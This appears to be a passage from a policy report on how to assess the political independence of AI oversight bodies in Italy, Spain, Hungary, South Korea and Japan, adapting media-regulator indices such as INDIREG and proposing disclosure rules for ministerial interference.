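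Italy kept both agencies in the final law. A legislative decree of 9 September 2026 then regulated the police's use of AI, as Fragala explains in *Italy's AI framework*. To judge whether Italy has met the Commission's condition, an assessor must know which authority supervises those police systems. If it is ACN, the prime minister's power to remove its director is incompatible with the 2016 directive.

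ACN is one of the few AI authorities old enough to be tested for removals of their leaders. Its first director general, Roberto Baldoni, took office in August 2021 under Mario Draghi and resigned in March 2023, less than five months after Giorgia Meloni became prime minister. Meloni's government appointed Bruno Frattasi, a career official of the interior ministry. Baldoni's departure counts against ACN on the vulnerability index, though it is a single case and happened before ACN began working on AI.

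### Spain: a new agency with a minister's deputy in the chair

Spain created a specialised agency, AESIA, in 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute describes it as an autonomous agency of the ministry for digital transformation. Spain has designated AESIA as the contact point and a market surveillance authority, but the Commission's list marked that decision as pending. A draft law that would complete the arrangements and make a directorate-general for AI the notifying authority had not passed by June 2026.

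Spain's AESIA has its own legal personality and manages its own assets, which the EU AI Office does not. But its statute, set out in a royal decree, makes the state secretary for digitalisation and AI the agency's president. A state secretary is a political appointee who ranks just below the minister, so the agency's president changes with the government. The same official is responsible for promoting AI in the Spanish economy.

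An assessor who read only the words "autonomous agency" would overrate AESIA's independence. Legal personality lets an organisation sign contracts, hire staff and own property, but it does not stop a politician from leading it. Gilardi's index would capture this only partly, through its questions on who appoints the head and whether the head may hold another government post. AESIA's day-to-day director is not the politician who leads it, so a coder who counted the director as the head would miss the politician's role entirely.

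### Hungary: the minister as regulator

In 2025, Viktor Orbán's government issued Government Decree 344/2025, which made the minister for enterprise development Hungary's market surveillance authority and contact point. The existing National Accreditation Authority became the notifying authority. The Future of Life Institute still listed this arrangement on 17 June 2026, five weeks after Péter Magyar took office. It is unclear whether Magyar's government has since changed it or intends to.

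The Media Council's statute scored 0.79 on Gilardi's index, but the government did not create an independent body for AI, and a ministry that regulates directly scores 0. The two arrangements may have differed less in practice than their scores do.

When a minister directly controls an AI authority, outsiders can easily see that it is not independent. The arrangement is also easy to reverse. Magyar's government could transfer the task by issuing another decree, and control passed to the new minister with the election in any case. Replacing the Media Council, by contrast, took a two-thirds majority.

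Hungary has one formally independent body in this field, its data protection authority. It is the only Hungarian body on the EU's list of authorities that protect fundamental rights under the AI Act, and it can demand the documentation of high-risk systems. It replaced the commissioner whose early removal led to the Court of Justice's 2014 ruling against Hungary.

### South Korea: an institute the minister may operate

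South Korea's AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024, took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 12 puts the country's AI safety institute into law, something Congress has never done for the American equivalent. The article allows the minister of science and ICT to operate an institute to protect people from the risks of AI. The institute's tasks include analysing those risks, researching evaluation methods, working on standards and cooperating with other countries.

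Article 12 provides that the minister "may" run the institute but does not require it, so a minister could close the institute without breaching the article. As passed, the article has no rule on how the government chooses the head, how long the head serves or who can dismiss them. It lets the government contribute to the institute's costs within the limits of the budget but guarantees no sum, and it leaves other matters to a presidential decree.

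The institute opened in November 2024, before the act was passed, as part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI). Its first head, Kim Myung-joo, came from a university. Working within ETRI puts some distance between the institute's researchers and the ministry's officials, but the minister still controls whether the institute continues, and ETRI depends on the government for much of its money.

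The science minister is responsible for enforcement. The ministry can investigate companies and order them to correct breaches, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, so there are no penalties to compare yet. Even after that, such a small fine would give a government little leverage over a large company. A public accusation from the ministry might do a company more harm.

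The most useful evidence of the institute's independence would be a published evaluation of a model from one of the Korean companies that the government is backing as national champions. The act aims both to promote the AI industry and to build trust in it, so the minister would have to accept unfavorable findings about companies the same ministry supports.

### Japan: a law that leaves out the institute

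Japan's parliament passed an AI law in May 2025, and the law came fully into force that September. Its main purpose is to promote AI research and use. It set up the AI Strategic Headquarters, which consists of the whole cabinet, and requires a national AI plan. The government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance and advice. Companies have a duty to cooperate, but the law has no penalties for refusing.

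The law does not mention Japan's AI Safety Institute. The institute opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency under the economy ministry, so its legal position depends on the rules for IPA. Under the general law on such agencies, the minister appoints IPA's head and sets its medium-term goals, and can dismiss the head only on listed grounds, which include poor results. This gives IPA's head a little protection, but it does not protect the institute's director.

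The lack of a statute matters less for Japan's institute than it would for one that decides cases. Much of what the institute has published is general guidance, such as its 2024 guides to evaluating AI systems and to red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). General guidance rarely helps or harms a single company, so politicians have little reason to interfere with it and assessors have little to test.

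Japan also shows that a body cannot be judged only by what its law omits. Japanese companies often follow official advice that they could legally ignore, so the government's guidance may carry more weight than the law suggests. How this affects the institute's independence depends on who writes the advice.

### The formal features compared

The answers in the table come from the text that created each body or, for Japan, from the 2025 AI law. For Italy, the table covers ACN, which has the most detailed founding text of the four. It omits Spain's authority because a state secretary leads it, and Hungary's because the authority is a minister.

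| Feature | EU AI Office | Italy's ACN | South Korea's institute | Japan's institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Commission decision, 2024 | Decree-law 82 of 2021 | AI Basic Act, Article 12, as passed | AI law of 2025, which does not mention it |
| Fixed term for the head | none | up to four years, extendable by up to four | none | none |
| Protection from dismissal | none | none; the prime minister can remove the head after a cabinet discussion | none | none |
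| Ban on instructions | none for the Office; the treaties protect commissioners | none | none | none |
| Own budget | no; redeployed staff and programme money | yes; the state sets the sum each year on the basis of the prime minister's estimate | no guaranteed sum; the government may contribute | none |
| Duty to publish | none | the prime minister reports to parliament each year on its work | none | none |

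None of the four texts prevents a politician from telling the body what to do. Publication rules may matter more for these bodies than terms of office, because an institute that only tests and advises has little besides its findings for a government to suppress. A duty to publish every completed evaluation by a set date, with exceptions for dangerous details, would be easy to draft and for outsiders to check. ACN's annual report is a weaker version of this, since it reaches parliament through the prime minister.

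All four would do badly on Gilardi's index, but this is poor evidence of capture, as it was for the British and American institutes. The record of conduct is also too thin to correct the impression that the texts give. Apart from ACN's change of director in 2023, most of the tests that worked on broadcasters have almost nothing to work on:

- **Penalties.** The EU AI Office has been able to enforce its rules only since August 2026, and South Korea's grace period runs until at least January 2027. Japan's law has no penalties.
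- **National cases in the EU.** Many states had no authority to bring them. The AI Act takes full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), which the service updated in October 2026, and lawmakers have delayed important rules on high-risk systems.
- **Changes of government.** Hungary's change in 2026 replaced the minister who was the authority, so it says nothing about whether an authority can resist a new government.

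Appointments are easier to follow. An assessor can already record who chose each head, who the candidates were and what political background the head has, and can keep dated copies of each body's published work. The assessor will then have a record to check if a report later disappears or a director leaves soon after an election.

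## Carrying out a full assessment of an AI oversight body

An assessor who examines a body's statute, appointments and decisions will often find conflicting evidence about its independence. Researchers have combined such evidence for media regulators since 2011, when several research institutes designed the INDIREG questionnaire for the European Commission. Nobody has built an equivalent for AI bodies, but the media tools are a good starting point, and assessors can learn from the mistakes in them.

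### INDIREG

INDIREG has 42 questions about the law and 36 about practice over the previous five years. They fall under five dimensions:

- **Status and powers:** whether anyone but a court can instruct the regulator or overturn its decisions, and whether it has used its powers even-handedly.
- **Financial autonomy:** who sets the budget, and whether the money has been sufficient and stable.
- **Autonomy of decision-makers:** the rules on appointment, terms and dismissal, and whether members have left under pressure.
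- **Knowledge:** the qualifications of members and senior staff, and their access to outside advice.
- **Accountability and transparency:** whether the regulator publishes its decisions, consults the public and faces appeals and audits.

Each answer scores between 0 and 1, as on Gilardi's index, and carries a low, medium or high weight. The result is ten scores, one for the law and one for practice in each dimension, with no overall total.

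INDIREG's designers weighted each item by how likely it was to let politicians or firms influence the regulator (Irion and Ledger 2013, *Measuring independence*). They left out any item that could both protect a regulator from influence and expose it to influence. INDIREG therefore measures the risk of influence, and a low score is a reason to investigate further.

Britain's Ofcom lost points because a minister appoints its board. The experts the INDIREG team consulted saw no real concern, since British appointments follow published, merit-based principles. Assessors need to make such corrections, but they can also use them to excuse a country they happen to trust. They should accept an explanation like this only if the record supports it, for example because ministers have appointed people from a rival party.

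### What INDIREG found

Irion, Ledger and colleagues applied the tool in *The Independence and Functioning of the Audiovisual Media Authority of Albania* (2014), after the speaker of the Albanian parliament requested a study. They interviewed 17 people and published their draft answers for comment. Vyskočániová's master's thesis, *Assessment of Independence of Audiovisual Media Regulators in Visegrád Countries* (2019), scored the laws of four more countries but not how their regulators work in practice.

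| Dimension | Albania, law | Albania, practice | Hungary, law | Poland, law | Czech Republic, law | Slovakia, law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status and powers | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Financial autonomy | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Decision-makers | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Knowledge | 0.43 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Accountability | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

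In Albania, the gap between law and practice was widest for decision-makers. Parliament dismissed the authority's chair in May 2014, and the board could not reach a quorum until October.

Even the 0.85 for Albanian law is misleading. Irion and colleagues considered the legal rules on decision-makers highly problematic because a 2013 law had given political parties a formal role in nominations. That one bad answer barely lowered the average because most other answers in the dimension were good.

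They also had to say whether the authority had treated similar breaches by different broadcasters alike, which is the question about selective enforcement. They answered "not applicable", and INDIREG leaves such answers out of the score. The 0.65 for status and powers in practice therefore includes no evidence on selective enforcement, but a reader who saw only the score could not know this.

Hungary's scores on INDIREG's five dimensions average 0.79, which happens to match its result on Gilardi's index and is the highest of the four Visegrád countries. But Hungary has the lowest score of the four for decision-makers, a weakness that a single total would not show.

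Vyskočániová also traced the careers of board members. Six of the 13 Czech members belonged to political parties, which the thesis considers a breach of Czech law. The six came from four different parties, whereas Fidesz had chosen every member in Hungary. Counting party ties therefore does not show whether several parties share a board or a single party controls it.

AVMS-RADAR, a 2015 study for the European Commission, revised INDIREG and updated its information on regulators.

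### Who fills in the questionnaires

INDIREG's designers recommended that a panel of people with different interests apply the tool together. But in a 2013 survey that Irion and Ledger describe, 12 of the 16 regulators that replied had applied it to themselves, and none knew of an outsider who had used it on a regulator. Several had cited the results to defend themselves against future interference, which gave them a reason to want a good score.

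Critics of the regulator often complete the other two questionnaires. The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom at the European University Institute publishes the Media Pluralism Monitor each year. A team of local experts answers about 200 questions for it, usually by choosing low, medium or high risk, though the centre's *MPM 2026 Questionnaire* (2026) also allows "No Data". The centre averages the answers into percentages, and a higher figure means more risk.

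The Monitor's indicator on the independence and effectiveness of the media authority belongs to an area called "fundamental protection", which also includes defamation law and journalists' access to information. Hungary scored 69 per cent in that area and 75 per cent overall (Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom, *Hungary 2026*, 2026). The Czech Republic scored 36 and 51 per cent (Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom, *The Czech Republic 2026*, 2026). The overall EU average was 49 per cent (Lusa, 2026).

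An area score is a poor measure of the regulator alone, so an assessor needs the indicator's own score and the answers behind it. Even these can mislead. The Monitor put the risk for Slovakia's media authority at only 15 per cent in 2017, but two years later Vyskočániová counted six of its nine members as a risk to its independence. The assessor also needs to check which year the results cover. The 2026 edition covers 2025, so its Hungarian results describe a Media Council that parliament has since removed.

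The International Press Institute and the Media and Journalism Research Center publish the Media Capture Monitoring Reports, which assess law and practice separately. In the January 2025 overview, the laws on media regulators in Bulgaria, Greece, Hungary, Poland and Romania met the standards of the European Media Freedom Act, but none of the five regulators was effectively independent. Finland met the standards in both law and practice. Slovakia's law met them only in part, but its regulator was effectively independent at the time.

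In these seven countries, every regulator that failed the assessment in practice had a law that passed it. The sample is too small, and too heavily drawn from countries with known problems, to estimate how often laws give false assurance in general. The same experts also judged both the law and the practice.

Hungary's media regulator, the National Media and Infocommunications Authority, criticized both publications in its *Evaluation of Media Freedom Reports Published in 2025* (2025). It objected that the Monitor's Hungarian team consisted of staff from the watchdog Mérték and one researcher from the university. Outside experts could comment, but the team was free to ignore what they said. The Media Capture report on Hungary named a single author.

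The regulator was hardly neutral, but these objections are fair. If Mérték's staff filled in the next questionnaire, they could be biased in the regulator's favor instead, because the Media Council's new chair is a former colleague.

The regulator also argued that its statute guaranteed its independence, and that a minister appoints Ireland's media regulator without attracting similar criticism. Finland's system supports part of this argument, because a ministry also appoints the head of its regulator. But anyone who accepts that a minister's power to appoint does not prove capture should also accept that a two-thirds rule in parliament does not prove independence.

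An assessor can reduce the bias by having two people with different political sympathies answer the questions separately and publishing their disagreements alongside the body's reply.

### An order of work

The steps below are ordered roughly from least to most work. Each ends in one of three results: "clear", "warning" or "cannot tell". The assessor should decide what counts as a warning before collecting the evidence. The assessor should also publish each "cannot tell" result and state what evidence was missing, because a body can cause that result by withholding its records.

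1. **The statute.** Score it on Gilardi's index and report the appointment rule separately. It is a warning if ministers can give instructions on individual cases, overturn decisions or dismiss the head at will. Return "cannot tell" if an important rule is in an unpublished agreement, or if a pending case may strike it down.
2. **The ease of changing the statute.** It is a warning if one party can rewrite the law alone, or if the body rests on a ministerial decision. Return "cannot tell" if the answer depends on a coalition partner that has not taken a position.
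3. **Appointments and departures.** Look for a board that one camp chose, rejected opposition candidates, and heads who leave early and let the government pick a successor. Return "cannot tell" if the body has had only one head and the same party has governed throughout.
4. **Money, staff and access.** A cut soon after an unwelcome finding is a warning. For a testing institute, so is losing access to models at a government's request. Return "cannot tell" if the budget is hidden within a ministry's total.
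5. **Decisions.** It is a warning if critics of the government fare worse than its friends in comparable cases and the seriousness of the breaches does not explain the gap. Return "cannot tell" if there are too few cases, or no list of the cases the body chose not to pursue.
6. **Response to rulings.** Disobeying a final judgment is a warning. Return "cannot tell" if nobody has sued or the judgment is too recent. For a body that takes no binding decisions, check its replies to auditors, parliamentary committees and outside researchers.

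A generous budget does not prove independence. Liberties called the Hungarian regulator's ample funding "the price of loyalty", and the regulator replied that this was a political opinion without evidence. Either could be right, so an assessor needs to read the budget together with the regulator's decisions.

The statute, the ease of changing it and the budget mostly show how exposed a body is to political interference, while appointments, decisions and responses to rulings show whether anyone has interfered. A finding of capture should therefore require one warning sign in appointments and another in decisions or responses to rulings. This rule will miss some captured bodies, particularly young ones with few decisions, but it prevents an assessor from calling a body captured merely because its founding law is weak.

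### The grid for three bodies

| Step | Media Council, end of 2021 | Media Council, autumn 2026 | UK AI Security Institute, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Clear: 0.79 on Gilardi's index | Clear: slightly lower score, but an opposition quota | Warning: no founding act |
| Ease of change | Warning: Fidesz and its ally held two thirds of parliament | Warning: Tisza holds two thirds | Warning: ministers can change it without legislation |
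| Appointments | Warning: Fidesz chose every member | Warning: parliament ended the old members' terms, and Tisza can block opposition nominees | Clear so far: a former adviser to Conservatives got the top job under Labour |
| Money, staff and access | Clear: fees and a stable legal basis | Cannot tell: too recent | Warning: generous funding, but Washington interrupted its access to models |
| Decisions | Warning: it rejected bids for faults it had overlooked in winners | Cannot tell: no major tender decided | Cannot tell: no full list of evaluations |
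| Rulings | Warning: it left a contract unsigned after a final judgment | Cannot tell: the Klubrádió judgment still needs a remedy | Cannot tell: no court cases, and a slow reply to one committee |

The results of the statute test differ most from those of the other tests. The Media Council passes it in 2021, when the other evidence was worst, while the statute counts against the British institute, where there is no sign that ministers have altered a finding. Tests of the same thing can also give conflicting results. The Council's appointments in 2021 would have passed on the vulnerability index alone, and the warning sign is who nominated the members.

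Adding up the results would make the assessment less reliable. If an assessor dropped every "cannot tell", as is done with "not applicable" in INDIREG, the Council would be clear on two of six steps in 2021 and one of three in 2026. Both are a third, although only the new Council has opposition nominees. The British institute would be clear on one of four, which would rank it below a Council that one party had filled.

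Under the rule above, the evidence supports a finding of capture only for the Council in 2021. The new Council shows one of the two warning signs the rule requires, and the tender for a Budapest talk station in 2027 should provide the first real evidence about its decisions. The British institute is very exposed, but nobody outside government can yet say whether ministers have influenced what it publishes.

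The 2021 finding also has weaknesses. The evidence on decisions and rulings comes largely from Mérték, so the two are not independent confirmations. That evidence also dates from 2012 and 2013, so an assessor who looked back only five years, as INDIREG does, would have missed it and might have had to return "cannot tell" for both. It is better to look back over the whole period in which the same party has controlled the appointments.

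### Laws that make interference leave a record

Many of the gaps in the grid exist because no law requires anyone to publish the missing information. A statute can require a public record of formal steps, though it cannot stop a minister from phoning a regulator. Several existing laws require such records, but none of those below was written for AI testing.

**Ministerial instructions.** Canada's Director of Public Prosecutions Act requires the attorney general to put any directive about a specific prosecution in writing and publish it in the official gazette. The attorney general can delay publication, but only until the case ends. Germany's telecoms act also requires ministries to publish their instructions to the telecoms regulator, the country's proposed contact point for AI.

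Rules that require directives to be published do not reveal private pressure. In 2019 Canada's ethics commissioner found that Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had improperly sought to influence the attorney general over the prosecution of the engineering company SNC-Lavalin. The attorney general had refused to issue a directive, so there was nothing to publish, and the public learned of the pressure from the press. The rule may still have helped, because if she had given in, she would have had to publish a directive.

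The EU regulation governing the European Data Protection Supervisor requires the Commission to publish a shortlist of at least three candidates for the post. Bulgaria's media regulator publishes the programmes proposed by candidates to run the public broadcasters, according to the Media Capture Monitoring overview. Publicity may deter good applicants who have not told their employers they are applying, so a law could limit publication to the finalists.

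**Votes and reasons.** The U.S. Federal Reserve Act requires the central bank to record the votes on its open-market policy, with the reasons, and to include them in its annual report. Albanian law required the media authority to publish its decisions but not to explain them. Irion and colleagues advised it to publish a searchable archive of reasoned decisions, along with the board's minutes. However, naming voters lets a government see who opposed it. Publishing the names after a delay reduces the immediate pressure, but not the risk to a member who wants reappointment.

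**Stopped and refused evaluations.** In the United States, inspectors general audit government departments from within. The defence secretary can stop an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, but the inspector general must report this to congressional committees within 30 days, and the secretary must then explain the decision. An AI law could require the same report and explanation when a minister halts an evaluation.

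It could also require the institute to report developers that refuse to submit a model. That would harm an institute that depends on developers' goodwill, since a company that fears bad publicity might avoid all contact. Publishing a yearly count of refusals without names would be a reasonable compromise, unless there are so few developers that everyone can guess which ones refused.

**Early departures.** The EU's audiovisual directive requires states to justify the dismissal of a media regulator's members and make the decision public. In the United States, the president must give Congress detailed reasons 30 days before removing an inspector general. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025 without that notice. The requirement made the breach easy to prove, and a federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

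Both rules cover only dismissals, so neither would have required an explanation when Mónika Karas resigned from the Media Council before the 2022 election. A law could require every departing head to state, in a short signed filing, whether anyone had asked them to leave and what post they were taking next.

Secrecy is the most serious problem for AI bodies. Britain's Online Safety Act lets a minister direct Ofcom to change a draft code of practice. The minister must normally give reasons, but can withhold them to protect national security, public safety or foreign relations. At an institute that tests models for hacking and weapons risks, a similar exception could apply to almost every instruction. The law could instead require the government to publish the date of each instruction and show its contents in confidence to a parliamentary committee.

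Without waiting for a statute, ministers could tell the British institute to publish a register of its evaluations. The register would list every evaluation with the developer, the start date and whether the work was finished, but leave out technical details. Outsiders could check it against developers' own release documents and ask about any missing tests.
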